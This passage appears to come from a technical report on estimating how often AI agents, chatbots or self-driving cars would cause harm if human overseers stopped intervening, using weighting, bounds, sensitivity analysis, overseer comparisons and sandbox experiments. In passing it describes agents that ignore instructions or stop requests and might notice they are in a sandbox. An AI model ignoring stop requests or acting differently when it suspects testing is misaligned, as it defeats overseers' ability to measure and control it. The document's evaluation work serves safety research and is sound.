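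*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) avoids these products by comparing replies by meaning. It gives more weight to human-rated replies from the old model if they resemble what the new model writes. On artificial data with little overlap, this produced smaller errors than importance sampling or the doubly robust estimator. The method could mislead when estimating harm, though, because two commands can be similar in meaning but differ in the detail that determines the harm, such as which folder they delete.

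*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) instead trains a model of the environment on the log and lets the new agent act in it. This also avoids the products, but simulating responses accurately is again difficult.

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) also applies off-policy evaluation, in this case to a health-coaching chatbot. It had to estimate the probabilities of the chatbot's original choices, and it capped every ratio at 50. It evaluates each turn separately and does not claim to give an unbiased value for long conversations. The cap affected at most 0.29% of the ratios, but even a few could matter in an estimate of harm. The largest weights belong to the kinds of runs that overseers nearly always stop, so a cap would usually make the AI look safer than it is.

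### Actions that overseers always stop

If overseers stop every command that changes a live customer database, the probability of continuing is zero and the weight would be 1/0.

Broad groups can hide this. Suppose 20 of the company's 60 interrupted high-risk runs had reached such a command, and the overseer had stopped all 20. The two-group calculation still gives each uninterrupted high-risk run a weight of 1.43, which assumes that those runs can represent these 20. Without that assumption, the estimate is 18 harms for the other 180 high-risk runs and 4.2 for the low-risk runs. The 20 database runs could add anything from 0 to 20 harms, so the harm rate is between 2.2% and 4.2%. Outcome regression would give a single number, but only by assuming that database commands resemble commands the overseer sometimes allowed.

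Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) face the same gap in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, which divides decisions between people and an AI. If people always choose the same action in some situation, nobody can infer from the data how another action would have turned out. One version of their method treats that consistency as a sign of expertise. For the company, the equivalent would be to count all 20 runs as harmful and report 4.2%. That may be reasonable if the commands would have erased the database, but not if the overseer was only enforcing a ban on all changes.

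Recording more detail about each case makes hidden confounding less likely, but it also makes the decision more predictable, so overlap is harder to achieve (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017, *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*). *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that many analyses need *strict overlap*, meaning that the probability of treatment stays a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. D'Amour and colleagues show that if this probability always stays between 5% and 95%, no classifier can predict the decisions with more than 95% accuracy.

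A company can test for overlap by training a classifier to predict its overseers' decisions from the log. If the classifier is almost always right, some histories have poor overlap. The company should then look for histories where an intervention was nearly certain, because weighting can't handle them.

If an automatic reviewer always gives the same verdict on the same history, and the log records all the information it used, there is no overlap between the histories where it intervened and those it left alone. Human inattention creates overlap. In Anthropic's trial of permission prompts, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so a log of similar overseers would contain many cases in which such a command went ahead.

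When there is no overlap, a company can still learn which stopped commands look most dangerous. Dyagilev and Saria trained a medical risk score on pairs of patient states labeled by which was more severe, because treatment habits affect these labels less than they affect later outcomes. Reviewers could compare pairs of stopped commands the same way, though the resulting ranking wouldn't give the company a harm rate.

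A company can also create overlap by randomizing some interventions. Because Sawarni and colleagues assigned reviews by coin toss, they knew that *e* was 0.5 at every step and didn't have to model the overseer. With known probabilities, the doubly robust estimator is unbiased even if its model of outcomes is wrong. They used it to estimate the effect of a single review.

They used *g-estimation* for the rule of never reviewing. This method estimates how much each review changed the final result and subtracts those effects from the runs that had reviews. Every run can contribute, not just the few with no reviews, but the answer depends on a correct model of how the effect varies. A company should keep such experiments to a sandbox or to actions it can easily undo, since half of the dangerous commands would otherwise go ahead.

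### The time between interventions

*Survival analysis* studies the time until an event occurs, and engineers use it to estimate how long a machine will run before it fails. Some researchers apply related methods to self-driving cars by treating each intervention as a failure. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analysed the disengagements that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019.

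| Company | Miles driven | Disengagements | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710,000 | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 1,279,000 | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 |

In their model, the expected number of disengagements on a given day is the miles driven that day multiplied by a rate that can change as the software develops. They treat a lower rate as a sign of a more reliable AI. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses the same measure to plan how much testing a car needs.

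But this rate describes the car and the safety driver together. If a car meets *d* dangerous situations per 1,000 miles, the driver steps in for a share *c* of them, and the driver also takes over *f* times when there is no danger, then

interventions per 1,000 miles = *d* × *c* + *f*

Suppose *d* is 0.1. A cautious driver who takes over in every dangerous situation, and another 0.4 times unnecessarily, has a takeover rate of 0.5. A relaxed driver who takes over in half of the dangerous situations, and never unnecessarily, has a rate of 0.05. The same car looks ten times as reliable with the relaxed driver. For the same reason, a falling rate could mean that the software is improving or that drivers have come to trust it too much.

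A survival analysis of the AI alone has to make harm the event and treat the intervention as censoring, with the weights *W*. At each step *k*, the analyst estimates the *hazard*, the chance that a run does harm at that step if it hasn't already:

hazard at *k* = weighted number of runs that first do harm at *k* / weighted number of runs still going just before *k*

The probability of harm over the whole run is the sum, across all steps, of each step's hazard multiplied by the estimated share of runs still going at that step.

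A run that finishes its task needs different treatment from one that an overseer stops. Morzywołek and colleagues faced a similar problem with patients who left intensive care alive and so could no longer die there. They treated discharge as a *competing event*, one that rules out the event of interest. If an analyst instead counted finished runs as censored, the estimate would describe agents that never finish, and the harm rate would be too high.

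Leaving out the weights would bring back the assumption that the stopped runs are no more dangerous than the rest. Medical researchers often make this kind of assumption without discussing it. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of models that predict death on dialysis. Five of the 16 time-to-death models in the review censored patients at transplantation, and none of those five studies addressed whether patients who received a transplant had the same outlook as those who didn't.

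## When overseers acted on something the log does not show

Weighting and regression treat two runs with the same recorded history as equally dangerous, which is wrong if the overseer knew something that nobody recorded. Suppose an agent asks 20 times to restart a company's payments server, and the requests look alike in the log. A colleague phones the overseer whenever a large transfer is in progress, so the overseer stops the 10 restarts that would cut one off and allows the other 10, which do no harm. An analyst who matches the stopped requests with the allowed ones would predict no harm, although all 10 stopped restarts might have lost a customer's money. The analyst would make the same prediction after collecting another 2,000 requests of this kind.

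Hidden confounding like this can also affect driving logs and chat transcripts. A safety driver might brake because a pedestrian glanced at a phone instead of at the car, while the log contains only the pedestrian's position and speed. A support worker might know that the bank has become slower, which the transcript does not show. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same gap between people and predictive models. A physician can use test results that have just come in, and a social worker can use what someone said on the phone, but the model has only the stored records.

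Replaying the run may not help. If the restored copy of the payments server has no transfer in progress, the restart will look harmless there too.

### Judges and algorithms

Much of the research on this problem concerns courts. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, no one can learn whether the defendant would have missed the court date or committed another crime. Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the problem its usual name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The "labels" are the outcomes, which are observed only for defendants whom judges release. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the judge's decision as censoring, and an overseer's intervention censors an agent's run in the same way. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have known a closely related problem as *verification bias*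 since at least 1983. If doctors order a definitive test for only some patients, estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy based on those patients can be misleading.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called *contraction*, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, since their outcomes are known. An algorithm then picks the riskiest of them for detention until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. Researchers can then compare how often the people released by each offended, without guessing any missing outcomes. Some of the same researchers later used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to simulate a release policy based on an algorithm's predictions. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate.

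Contraction works for rules that are stricter than the most lenient human. A company can't use it to evaluate removing its overseer, because a rule of never intervening is more lenient than any overseer. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, ran into this problem while advising a company that made small loans. If an officer approved a loan that an algorithm would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right, but if the officer refused a loan that the algorithm would have approved, there was no repayment to record.

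*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw a risk-scoring algorithm's recommendation either to release the person without payment or to require cash bail. This tested whether the recommendations helped the judge, and they made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The judge made the final decision in every case, so the experiment had no cases in which the algorithm decided alone.

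The researchers could still compute what the algorithm would have recommended in every case. The relevant outcome was missing whenever the judge demanded bail, but this affected the comparison only when the algorithm would have released the person. Of the 943 cases that the judge decided without the recommendation, 89 (9.4%) were of this kind. In each of them, either the judge or the algorithm was wrong, but not both. Using the 943 cases alone, the difference between their error rates could therefore vary by about 19 points, twice 9.4. Adding the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation can narrow this range.

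Even so, some conclusions held across the whole range. The algorithm would have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge did, and its overall error rate was significantly higher when the outcome was violent crime. Llama 3, an open language model given the same information about each person, was also too harsh. The conclusions about the algorithm were easier to reach because it was usually stricter when it disagreed with the judge. In 195 of the 943 cases, it would have demanded bail where the judge did not, and the outcomes of those cases are on record.

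### Worst-case bounds

The company with 1,000 agent runs has no such help, because all 100 of its missing outcomes matter if it removes the overseer. Its bounds remain 1.8% and 11.8%, whatever the overseer knew. They assume only that the company counted the 18 harmful runs correctly and that the 900 uninterrupted runs would have ended the same way without an overseer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise reports a range instead of a single value when the decision-maker may have seen more than the record contains.

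The lower limit rises to 2.0%, the rate among the uninterrupted runs, if the interrupted runs were at least as risky as the rest. That assumption can fail, though it seems safe for people whose job is to prevent harm. About a fifth of the interruptions that Anthropic sorted by reason were unrelated to any fault in the agent's work. Extra information doesn't always improve people's decisions either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The company should read the overseer's reasons before it raises the lower limit.

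Facts about individual runs can lower the upper limit. If the AI was working on disposable copies in 30 of the interrupted runs and could not have harmed anyone, at most 70 would have ended in harm, and the limit falls to 8.8%.

Wide bounds may still be enough for a decision. A company that requires a harm rate below 1% can rule out removing the overseer, because even the lower bound is above 1%. A company that requires a rate below 5% can't decide from the bounds alone, because 5% falls between them.

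Bounds are useful for agents whose overseers seldom intervene. In the Codex snapshot described earlier, the reviewer denied 7 of 720 actions, so the bounds on the share of harmful actions would be only about 1 percentage point apart. Bounds are useless for Waymo's 2019 test drives, which, by the earlier rough calculation, included at least 29,000 disengagements. If every disengagement had prevented a contact, the rate would have been about 4,800 contacts per million miles instead of 3.0. The bounds are often too wide for chat logs too. In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users objected on 45.7% of turns, so the bounds would be about 46 percentage points apart.

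### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Worst-case bounds hold even if the overseer foresaw every outcome perfectly. *Sensitivity analysis* measures how much the overseer would have to know, beyond what the log contains, for a conclusion to change.

Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, use a common version called the marginal sensitivity model. One of their examples is a customer-service worker who hears how upset a caller is and offers compensation accordingly, although the computer system has nowhere to record emotion. The model limits the effect of such knowledge with a number Γ (gamma), which is at least 1:

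1/Γ ≤ true odds of intervention / odds estimated from the log ≤ Γ

The odds of an intervention are the chance of an intervention divided by the chance of none. The true odds take into account how the run would have ended if left alone. If Γ is 1, the overseer's decision depended on nothing relevant outside the log. If Γ is 3, hidden information could have made the true odds as high as three times the odds estimated from the log, or as low as a third of them.

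In the company's high-risk group, the overseer interrupted 60 runs and left 140 alone, so the odds were 60/140, or about 0.43. Fourteen of the uninterrupted runs ended in harm. If Γ is 1, the interrupted runs would have included 14 × 0.43 = 6 harmful ones, and the same calculation adds 0.2 for the low-risk group. For a larger Γ, the total of 6.2 can be multiplied or divided by Γ:

| Γ | Possible values of *h* | Harm rate without interventions |
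|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 3.1 to 12.4 | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| 3 | 2.1 to 18.6 | 2.0% to 3.7% |
| 5 | 1.2 to 31.1 | 1.9% to 4.9% |

If the company would remove the overseer only at a harm rate below 3%, the estimate of 2.4% supports removal as long as Γ is below about 1.9. The replays suggested that *h* is 30, which would require a Γ of about 4.8.

Whether a Γ of 4.8 is plausible depends on how strongly overseers respond to the kinds of factors the log might omit. The company can gauge this from the factors it did record. Among high-risk runs in which the agent had ignored an instruction, the overseer interrupted 45 and left 15 alone. Those odds of 3 are seven times the odds for the whole high-risk group, so an analyst who had left this factor out would have needed a Γ of 7 to allow for it. A hidden cause of similar strength is quite possible. But once the company accounts for ignored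 instructions, the estimate of *h* is already about 28, and a Γ of about 1.1 would be enough to reach 30.

Gao and Yin give a toy example in which ignoring a hidden cause leads to the wrong choice. Half of all cases have a hidden condition, and people treat 80% of the cases that have it but only 20% of those that don't. Based on the log, treating everyone appears to reduce risk by 1.6 units, compared with 1.2 for the people's own decisions. But treating everyone would actually reduce it by only 1.0, because the log mostly shows treatment given to those who benefit. With Γ set to 4, the possible reduction from treating everyone ranges from 1.0 to 4. Their method judges a policy by its worst case, and 1.0 is below 1.2, so it correctly leaves the decisions to people.

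The weakness of sensitivity analysis is that someone has to choose Γ, and a factor that people recorded may be a poor guide to one that nobody thought of. Like weighting, it also fails for the database commands that the overseer always stopped.

It suits chatbot replies that staff review, because the logs usually contain many similar replies that staff sent unchanged, and the company can ask staff what they knew. It also suits agents if overseers sometimes let dangerous-looking commands through. It suits safety drivers poorly, because they prevent nearly all crashes of some kinds. Among Waymo's angled contacts, 14 occurred only in simulation and one in reality, so the odds of a takeover before such a contact were about 14 to 1. The odds at similar-looking moments in ordinary traffic would be far lower, so Γ would have to be very large.

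### Comparing overseers

Some overseers intervene more readily than others. If overseers are assigned to runs at random, they all receive the same mix of dangerous and harmless runs, including dangers that the log doesn't show. Any lasting difference in their harm rates must then come from the overseers. Decision-makers can differ widely. Leslie, an economist, cites a 1932 study of New Jersey judges who were randomly assigned convicted defendants. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of defendants and the most lenient 33.6%.

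Suppose the overseer of the company's 1,000 runs has a more lenient colleague, who handles another 1,000 runs. The lenient overseer interrupts 5% and sees harm in 3.3%, while the strict one interrupts 10% and sees harm in 1.8%. The harm rate is 1.5 percentage points higher where the interruption rate is 5 points lower. If going from 5% to no interruptions raises the harm rate by the same amount, the harm rate with no interruptions is 3.3% + 1.5% = 4.8%.

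The straight line is probably too low. Overseers tend to stop the most alarming runs first, so the lenient overseer's 50 interruptions should include the clearest dangers. The strict overseer's extra 50 are more likely to be borderline, and even those prevented 15 harms. The clearest cases would have prevented more:

| Harms prevented by the lenient overseer's 50 interruptions | Harm rate without interventions |
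|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8% |
| 15, as the straight line assumes | 4.8% |
| 25 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 8.3% |

The first row is possible if the lenient overseer is inattentive rather than tolerant, and mostly stops harmless runs while missing dangerous ones. The straight line would then be too high. Chance adds further error, which grows with distance from the data. With 1,000 runs per overseer, the 95% interval around 4.8% is about 2.4% to 7.2%.

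A company can avoid relying on the straight line by calculating bounds from both overseers. Of the lenient overseer's 1,000 runs, 33 ended in harm, so the rate without interventions is at least 3.3%. Another 917 ended harmlessly without an interruption, so at most 83 would have ended in harm, or 8.3%. This range is half as wide as the original one. Both limits come from the lenient overseer here, but D'Amour explains that they can come from different decision-makers. The lower limit comes from whoever revealed more harmful outcomes, and the upper limit from whoever revealed more harmless ones.

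*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) used bounds of this kind to study what would happen if New York City judges released every defendant before trial, which is comparable to removing the overseer. The bounds were narrow enough to suggest that the additional people released would break the rules more often than those judges already release. The method doesn't require judges to agree on which defendants are riskiest, which is useful because tests often show that judges disagree.

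It does require judges to affect outcomes only through the release decision. An overseer breaks this condition by giving the agent advice, rewriting its instructions or repairing a shared file. If the strict overseer also writes clearer instructions, part of the 1.5-point difference comes from the instructions, and the estimate for a company with no overseer is wrong. Announcing the overseers' removal could also change how agents behave. Kolesár and colleagues similarly warn that releasing more defendants might weaken deterrence.

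A less drastic change may need no extrapolation. If the lenient overseer took over all the runs, the expected harm rate would be 3.3%. Telling the strict overseer to interrupt only 5% of runs could result in a different harm rate, because the two overseers might choose different runs to interrupt. For a similar quota on New York judges, Kolesár and colleagues found that the data gave no information about the additional defendants until they assumed a limit on how often judges could disagree. They based that limit on panels of judges who had ruled on the same cases. A company could measure disagreement among overseers by showing them the same recorded runs, although a recording would leave out anything an overseer learned by phone.

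Assignment to overseers also has to be random in practice. If the strict overseer works nights, when agents do riskier maintenance, the comparison fails. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) gives the example of US patent applications. These go to specialist groups and are then assigned almost at random within each group, so researchers compare examiners only within the same group and year. A company could compare overseers within the same shift and type of task.

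When many overseers each handle only a few runs, the measure of an overseer's strictness partly reflects how dangerous those runs were, which random assignment was supposed to rule out. For example, an overseer who stops one of ten runs has an interruption rate of 10%, but the rate would have been zero without that run. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that this pushes the result towards the biased comparison of interrupted and uninterrupted cases. They solve this by leaving each case out when measuring the strictness of the person who handled it.

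Comparing overseers works well for AI agents and reviewed chats, because there are many cases and software can assign them to overseers at random. A company can also randomly assign safety drivers to cars and routes, but crashes are too rare for a precise comparison. Waymo had only 18 actual contacts in 6.1 million miles, so most drivers would have had none.

### Withholding interventions at random

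The most direct remedy is to let some of the stopped runs continue. The company moves the work into a sandbox with no connection to live systems. When the overseer presses the stop button, the software records the request, then randomly stops the agent or lets it continue, with equal probability. Because this draw comes after the overseer's decision, the stopped and continued runs don't differ systematically in what the overseer knew.

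If 50 of 100 runs continue and 15 end in harm, the estimate of *h* is 30. The 95% interval for the harm rate among such runs is about 18% to 45%, so *h* would be between 18 and 45, without any assumption about hidden causes. Since nothing in the sandbox can hurt anyone, the company could let all 100 continue. But overseers who discovered that the button never worked would probably stop paying attention.

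Delaying the intervention is a milder version. The agent might get another ten steps before the stop takes effect, which limits the damage but reveals only the harm that occurs within those steps.

The experiment assumes that runs in the sandbox resemble runs in ordinary use. They may differ if the agent notices it is in a sandbox, or if the sandbox lacks whatever worried the overseer, such as a transfer in progress. Overseers may also press the button earlier if they know it might not work, and the experiment would then measure a different set of interventions from those in ordinary use.

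Continuing every stopped run may be too expensive, so the company has to choose which ones to continue. *Hidden Tails* (2026) recommends ranking cases by how much uncertainty each revealed outcome would remove per unit of cost. The uncertainty is about the average loss among the worst cases, so damage to a customer database matters much more than a misnamed file. If the company only wants to count harmful runs, each revealed outcome narrows the bounds by the same 0.1 percentage points, so it should start with the runs that are cheapest to continue.

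Withholding an intervention on public roads would be unethical. If a safety driver brakes for a van and a random draw cancels the braking, the people in the van face a risk they never agreed to. Even delaying the braking by half a second lets a car at 15 metres per second travel another 7.5 metres. Developers can withhold interventions on a closed track with dummy cars, as long as nobody is in danger.

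A developer could also randomise the information a person receives and leave the decision to that person, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did in court. Some safety drivers, chosen at random, could get an extra warning when the software is uncertain. If the warnings led to more takeovers, the developer could compare drives with and without them as it would compare strict and lenient overseers. This would be a weak test of a car with no driver, because a person still prevents most of the crashes.

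A company that reviews its chatbot's replies can sometimes leave a mistake uncorrected if it is ready to cover the cost. For example, it could let the chatbot promise a customer a refund in two days, and then pay the money within two days. The company would learn how real customers reply to the promise, but not what happens when the money doesn't arrive. It should not do this when the chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine, because the customer might act on the reply before anyone could correct it.

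## Testing the estimates against known outcomes

A company that withholds some interventions at random can see how those runs end. Without such an experiment, it can still check an estimate by trying the method on runs whose endings it already knows, comparing the forecast with what happens once the overseer is gone, or seeing whether different methods give the same answer. Tests on known endings are the strongest because they compare a prediction and an outcome for the same run. The other two checks are weaker because other things have usually changed by the time an overseer is gone, and agreement between methods doesn't involve real outcomes.

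### Hiding the endings

The company takes runs that nobody interrupted, cuts each one off partway through as if an overseer had stepped in, and uses replay to predict the ending. Each cut should come at a point that resembles a real intervention, because random cuts would mostly test the method on uneventful moments. If overseers tend to stop agents around step 40, just before a deletion, the company should cut the other runs at a similar stage, before a similar deletion.

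The tool simulator must not have access to the rest of the log, just as it wouldn't after a real intervention. The company should also decide what counts as harm before anyone looks at the endings.

Suppose the company does this with the 140 high-risk runs that the overseer left alone. Replay predicts 18 harms in these runs, but 14 occurred, so it overstates harm by a factor of 18/14, or 1.29. If it overstates harm in the interrupted runs by the same factor, the 30 expected harms become 23. Adding the 18 harms observed among all 900 uninterrupted runs gives 41 in 1,000, so the estimated harm rate falls from 4.8% to 4.1%.

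The factor is uncertain. Even if replay's probabilities were exactly right, the number of harmful runs could easily range from about 11 to 25. The 14 observed harms are consistent with a long-run rate of 6% to 16%, which puts the true factor between 0.8 and 2.1 and the corrected *h* between 14 and 37.

### Why the correction may not carry over

The overseer chose which runs to interrupt, and replay may make different errors on those runs. Most of the interrupted high-risk runs were ones in which the agent had ignored an instruction, but few of the uninterrupted ones were. Suppose replay's errors differ between the two kinds:

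| | Uninterrupted high-risk runs | Harms predicted | Actual harms | Expected harms among interrupted runs | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had ignored an instruction | 15 | 8 | 9 | 25 | 28 |
| Had not | 125 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 140 | 18 | 14 | 30 | About 31 |

Replay overstates harm overall but slightly understates it in the runs that most resemble the interrupted ones. Correcting each kind of run separately raises *h* to about 31, whereas the single correction factor lowered it to 23. The separate correction is uncertain too, because most of it depends on 15 runs.

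The test can also make an accurate replay look wrong. The overseer stopped any run that became alarming later, so the 140 runs exclude those, but a replay with no overseer includes such continuations. Suppose the company draws five continuations from each run, 700 in all, and 90 end in harm, the same rate as 18 in 140. If the overseer would have stopped 50 of the 700, including 25 of the harmful ones, the remaining 650 contain 65 harms, or 10%, which matches the rate in the log. The replay would then be accurate, and dividing 30 by 1.29 would introduce an error.

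The company can check for this by showing the continuations to an overseer and leaving out those the overseer would have stopped. It could also use test runs recorded with no overseer. Neither method helps with the 20 database commands that the overseer always stopped, because no uninterrupted run contains one.

The company should therefore report 4.8% along with the test result, and treat 4.1% as one possible correction. The test is better at catching large failures. If replay had predicted no harms or 60 harms among the 140 runs, the company would know not to trust replay's estimate for the other 100.

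### A similar test with real cars

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, ran something close to a hidden-ending test on a self-driving car. For each of 138 recorded drives through intersections and 75 on curvy roads, they replayed 2 seconds, simulated the next 8 seconds, and compared the result with what the car had done. The correlation between simulated and real values was above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest vehicle and how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane.

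This is encouraging for the few seconds that follow a takeover, but correlation doesn't detect a constant error. If a simulator always placed the nearest vehicle 3 metres too far away, the correlation would still be perfect, and the simulator would miss near-collisions. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call this failure false confidence, as opposed to false alarms about problems that don't really occur. Their review, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, covers 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Of these, 132 compared simulation with reality directly, but only 34 measured safety outcomes, and 26 of those reported collision rates.

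Luo and colleagues also show how to combine a few real outcomes with many simulated ones. In its simplest form, their method adds the average error found in the paired tests to the simulated average:

corrected rate = simulated rate on new cases + (real rate − simulated rate on paired cases)

For the company, that gives 30% + (10% − 12.9%), or about 27 harms among the 100 interrupted runs. Dividing by 1.29 gave 23, so even the choice between correcting by subtraction and correcting by division changes the estimate.

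Luo and colleagues' method can save a lot of testing. With simulation, 138 real drives estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections as precisely as 807 real drives alone. The method saved almost no testing for a four-legged robot, where the correlation between simulated and real errors in its speed was only 0.07. It also assumes that the paired cases and the new ones come from the same population. Luo and colleagues warn that developers often break this assumption by collecting data mainly from safety-critical situations. An overseer's choices break it too.

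### Scoring the predictions

A method can get the total right without distinguishing dangerous runs from safe ones. The *Brier score* tests both. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all runs, where *p* is the predicted probability of harm and *y* is the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for none), so lower is better. Predicting 10% for all 140 runs gets the total exactly right and scores 0.090. Predicting replay's average for each of the two kinds of run in the table overestimates the total but scores better, at 0.062.

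A method has good *calibration* if its predicted probabilities match the actual rates of harm. For example, harm should occur in about 30% of the runs that it puts at 30%. A common measure of calibration error is the average absolute gap between predicted and actual rates across groups of runs, weighted by group size. With the two kinds of run as groups, this average is 4.3 percentage points. The gap between the overall predicted and actual rates is only 2.9 points because the two groups' errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel.

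Seshadri and colleagues found that errors cancelled out much more than this. They sorted shopping tasks into six equal groups by how often an AI agent had succeeded in five tries with a simulated shopper, from never to always. This made the average success rate with simulated shoppers 50%, compared with 45.2% with people in the United States. These averages differed by only 4.8 points, but the average gap within the groups was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with simulated shoppers, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded three times in five.

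Chance probably explains part of this. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, and would then fall in the lowest group by bad luck. An investigator who groups runs by replay's predictions should draw fresh continuations and compare those with the real outcomes.

Any score also needs a baseline, because real outcomes vary too. When Zhou and colleagues gave the same customer-service tasks to three separate groups of people, the groups differed from one another by 8.1 points on a similar measure. When GPT-4o played the customer, the difference from people was only slightly larger, at 9.6 points, even though GPT-4o wrote far fewer short messages than people did. DeepSeek-V3.1, the simulator most like people overall, differed from them by 11.9 points. The gap between the two simulators is within the margin of error, but these results give no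 reason to think that a more lifelike simulator predicts outcomes better.

The company should also check that about 95% of its 95% intervals contain the real result. A single run either ends in harm or doesn't, so the company has to predict a range for each group of runs, such as those for one type of task, and it needs many groups. In the experiment by Sawarni and colleagues on reviewing an agent's actions, eight of nine measured results fell inside the model's 95% intervals. That is consistent with 95% coverage, but intervals with only 80% coverage would do at least as well 44% of the time.

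Very wide intervals nearly always contain the true value, so an *interval score* penalises width as well as misses. For a 95% interval, the score is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the interval misses the true value. If the actual number of harms is 14, a range of 11 to 25 contains it and scores 14, the width of the range. A range of 16 to 20 misses by 2 and scores 4 + 80 = 84.

### Testing weighting against an experiment

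Predicting the hidden endings of uninterrupted runs is a poor test of weighting and outcome regression, because both methods learn from uninterrupted runs. A model could predict all of those endings correctly and still be wrong about the interrupted runs if the overseer acted on information that isn't in the log.

Medical researchers test such methods by taking a question that a randomised trial has already answered, estimating the answer again from ordinary patient records, and comparing the two. The company could do the same with its sandbox experiment on ignored stop requests, which put *h* between 18 and 45. Weighting with two risk groups fails this test because it gave 6, while weighting that also used ignored instructions passes with 28. However, passing in the sandbox doesn't show that a method accounts for information that overseers have only in ordinary use.

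### Waymo with and without a safety driver

The most natural way to check an estimate is to remove the overseer and count the actual outcomes. Waymo appears to have done this. Schwall and colleagues estimated 7.7 contacts per million miles from test drives with a safety driver and simulations of what would have happened without each takeover. *Safety Performance of the Waymo Rider-Only Automated Driving System* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) then reported 20 contacts in Waymo's first million miles with nobody behind the wheel.

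Chance doesn't explain the gap, because 20 contacts are compatible with a long-run rate of 12 to 31 per million miles, while the earlier figure had a range of 5.7 to 10.2. At face value, the simulations missed more than half of the contacts. But the two studies differ in several ways:

| | 2020 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 6.1 million miles, nearly all with a safety driver | 1 million miles with no driver |
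| Place | Phoenix area | Parts of California and Arizona |
| Software | Mainly from 2019 | Later versions |
| Contacts | 18 actual, 29 simulated | 20 actual |
| Most serious contacts | 8 severe enough to set off an airbag | 2 comparable to police-reported crashes in which a vehicle was towed |

Differences between cities alone could account for most of the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) presents the crashes Waymo reported to federal regulators between June 2025 and April 2026, with estimated mileage for each city. The rates work out to 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 7.0 in San Francisco, which is 2.4 times as high. The 2020 forecast was based entirely on Phoenix. The mileage is approximate, and the counts cover only reportable crashes, not all contacts.

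The types of contact differ too. Eight of the 20 driverless contacts involved parking. The 2020 study has no parking category, but it includes only two contacts with a reversing vehicle, which usually happen in car parks. Without the parking contacts, 12 remain, and the range for the driverless rate becomes 6 to 21, which overlaps with the forecast. The published figures can't show whether the cars parked more often in the later period or the earlier method missed this kind of contact.

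The 2020 study also predicted about 2.5 contacts per million miles with crossing or turning vehicles. Such contacts typically happen at intersections, but none of the 20 driverless contacts was related to an intersection. If the forecast was right and nothing had changed, there was still about a 9% chance of seeing none in a million miles. But Waymo had used the 2019 takeovers to improve its software, so the forecast may have helped prevent these contacts.

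The agreement is better for the most serious contacts. The 8 airbag-level contacts amount to 1.3 per million miles, compared with 2 tow-away crashes. But the two categories are defined differently, and a count of 2 would fit almost any plausible forecast.

In *Interpreting Safety Outcomes*, Waymo's own note on the two papers, Favaro, Victor and colleagues (2023) stress that the miles came from different kinds of operation and that only the 2020 data included simulated contacts. They don't use the later count to judge the earlier forecast. They argue that a company should combine driverless experience, supervised tests and simulation when it decides whether new software is ready, and should rely more on observed driverless results as they accumulate. This is sensible advice for a safety decision, but it doesn't establish how accurate the simulated contacts were, and the two studies neither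 confirm nor refute the method.

A fair test would remove only the safety driver and keep the software, area and definition of contact the same. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025, so mileage is no longer the obstacle. But the forecast rests on only 47 contacts, which gives it a margin of error of about 30% either way, and more driverless miles could not reveal an error in the method smaller than that. Testing is easier for OpenAI's chatbots, because Williams and colleagues could apply the same measurements before and after a release.

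The company with 1,000 agent runs could do another 1,000 without an overseer, on tasks whose damage it can undo. It would expect about 48 harms if replay's estimate of 4.8% is right, and about 24 if the 2.4% from weighting with two risk groups is right, so 1,000 runs would be enough to tell these estimates apart. Telling 4.8% from 4.1% would take several thousand runs. If the company has meanwhile fixed faults that the replays exposed, it should run the old version too, because the fixes will otherwise make a good forecast look too pessimistic.

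### When different methods agree

The company's estimated harm rate was 4.8% using replay and 4.6% using weighting with the finer groups. This agreement is reassuring because the methods have different weaknesses. Replay can fail if the agent notices that it is in a simulation, while weighting can fail if the overseer had information that isn't in the log.

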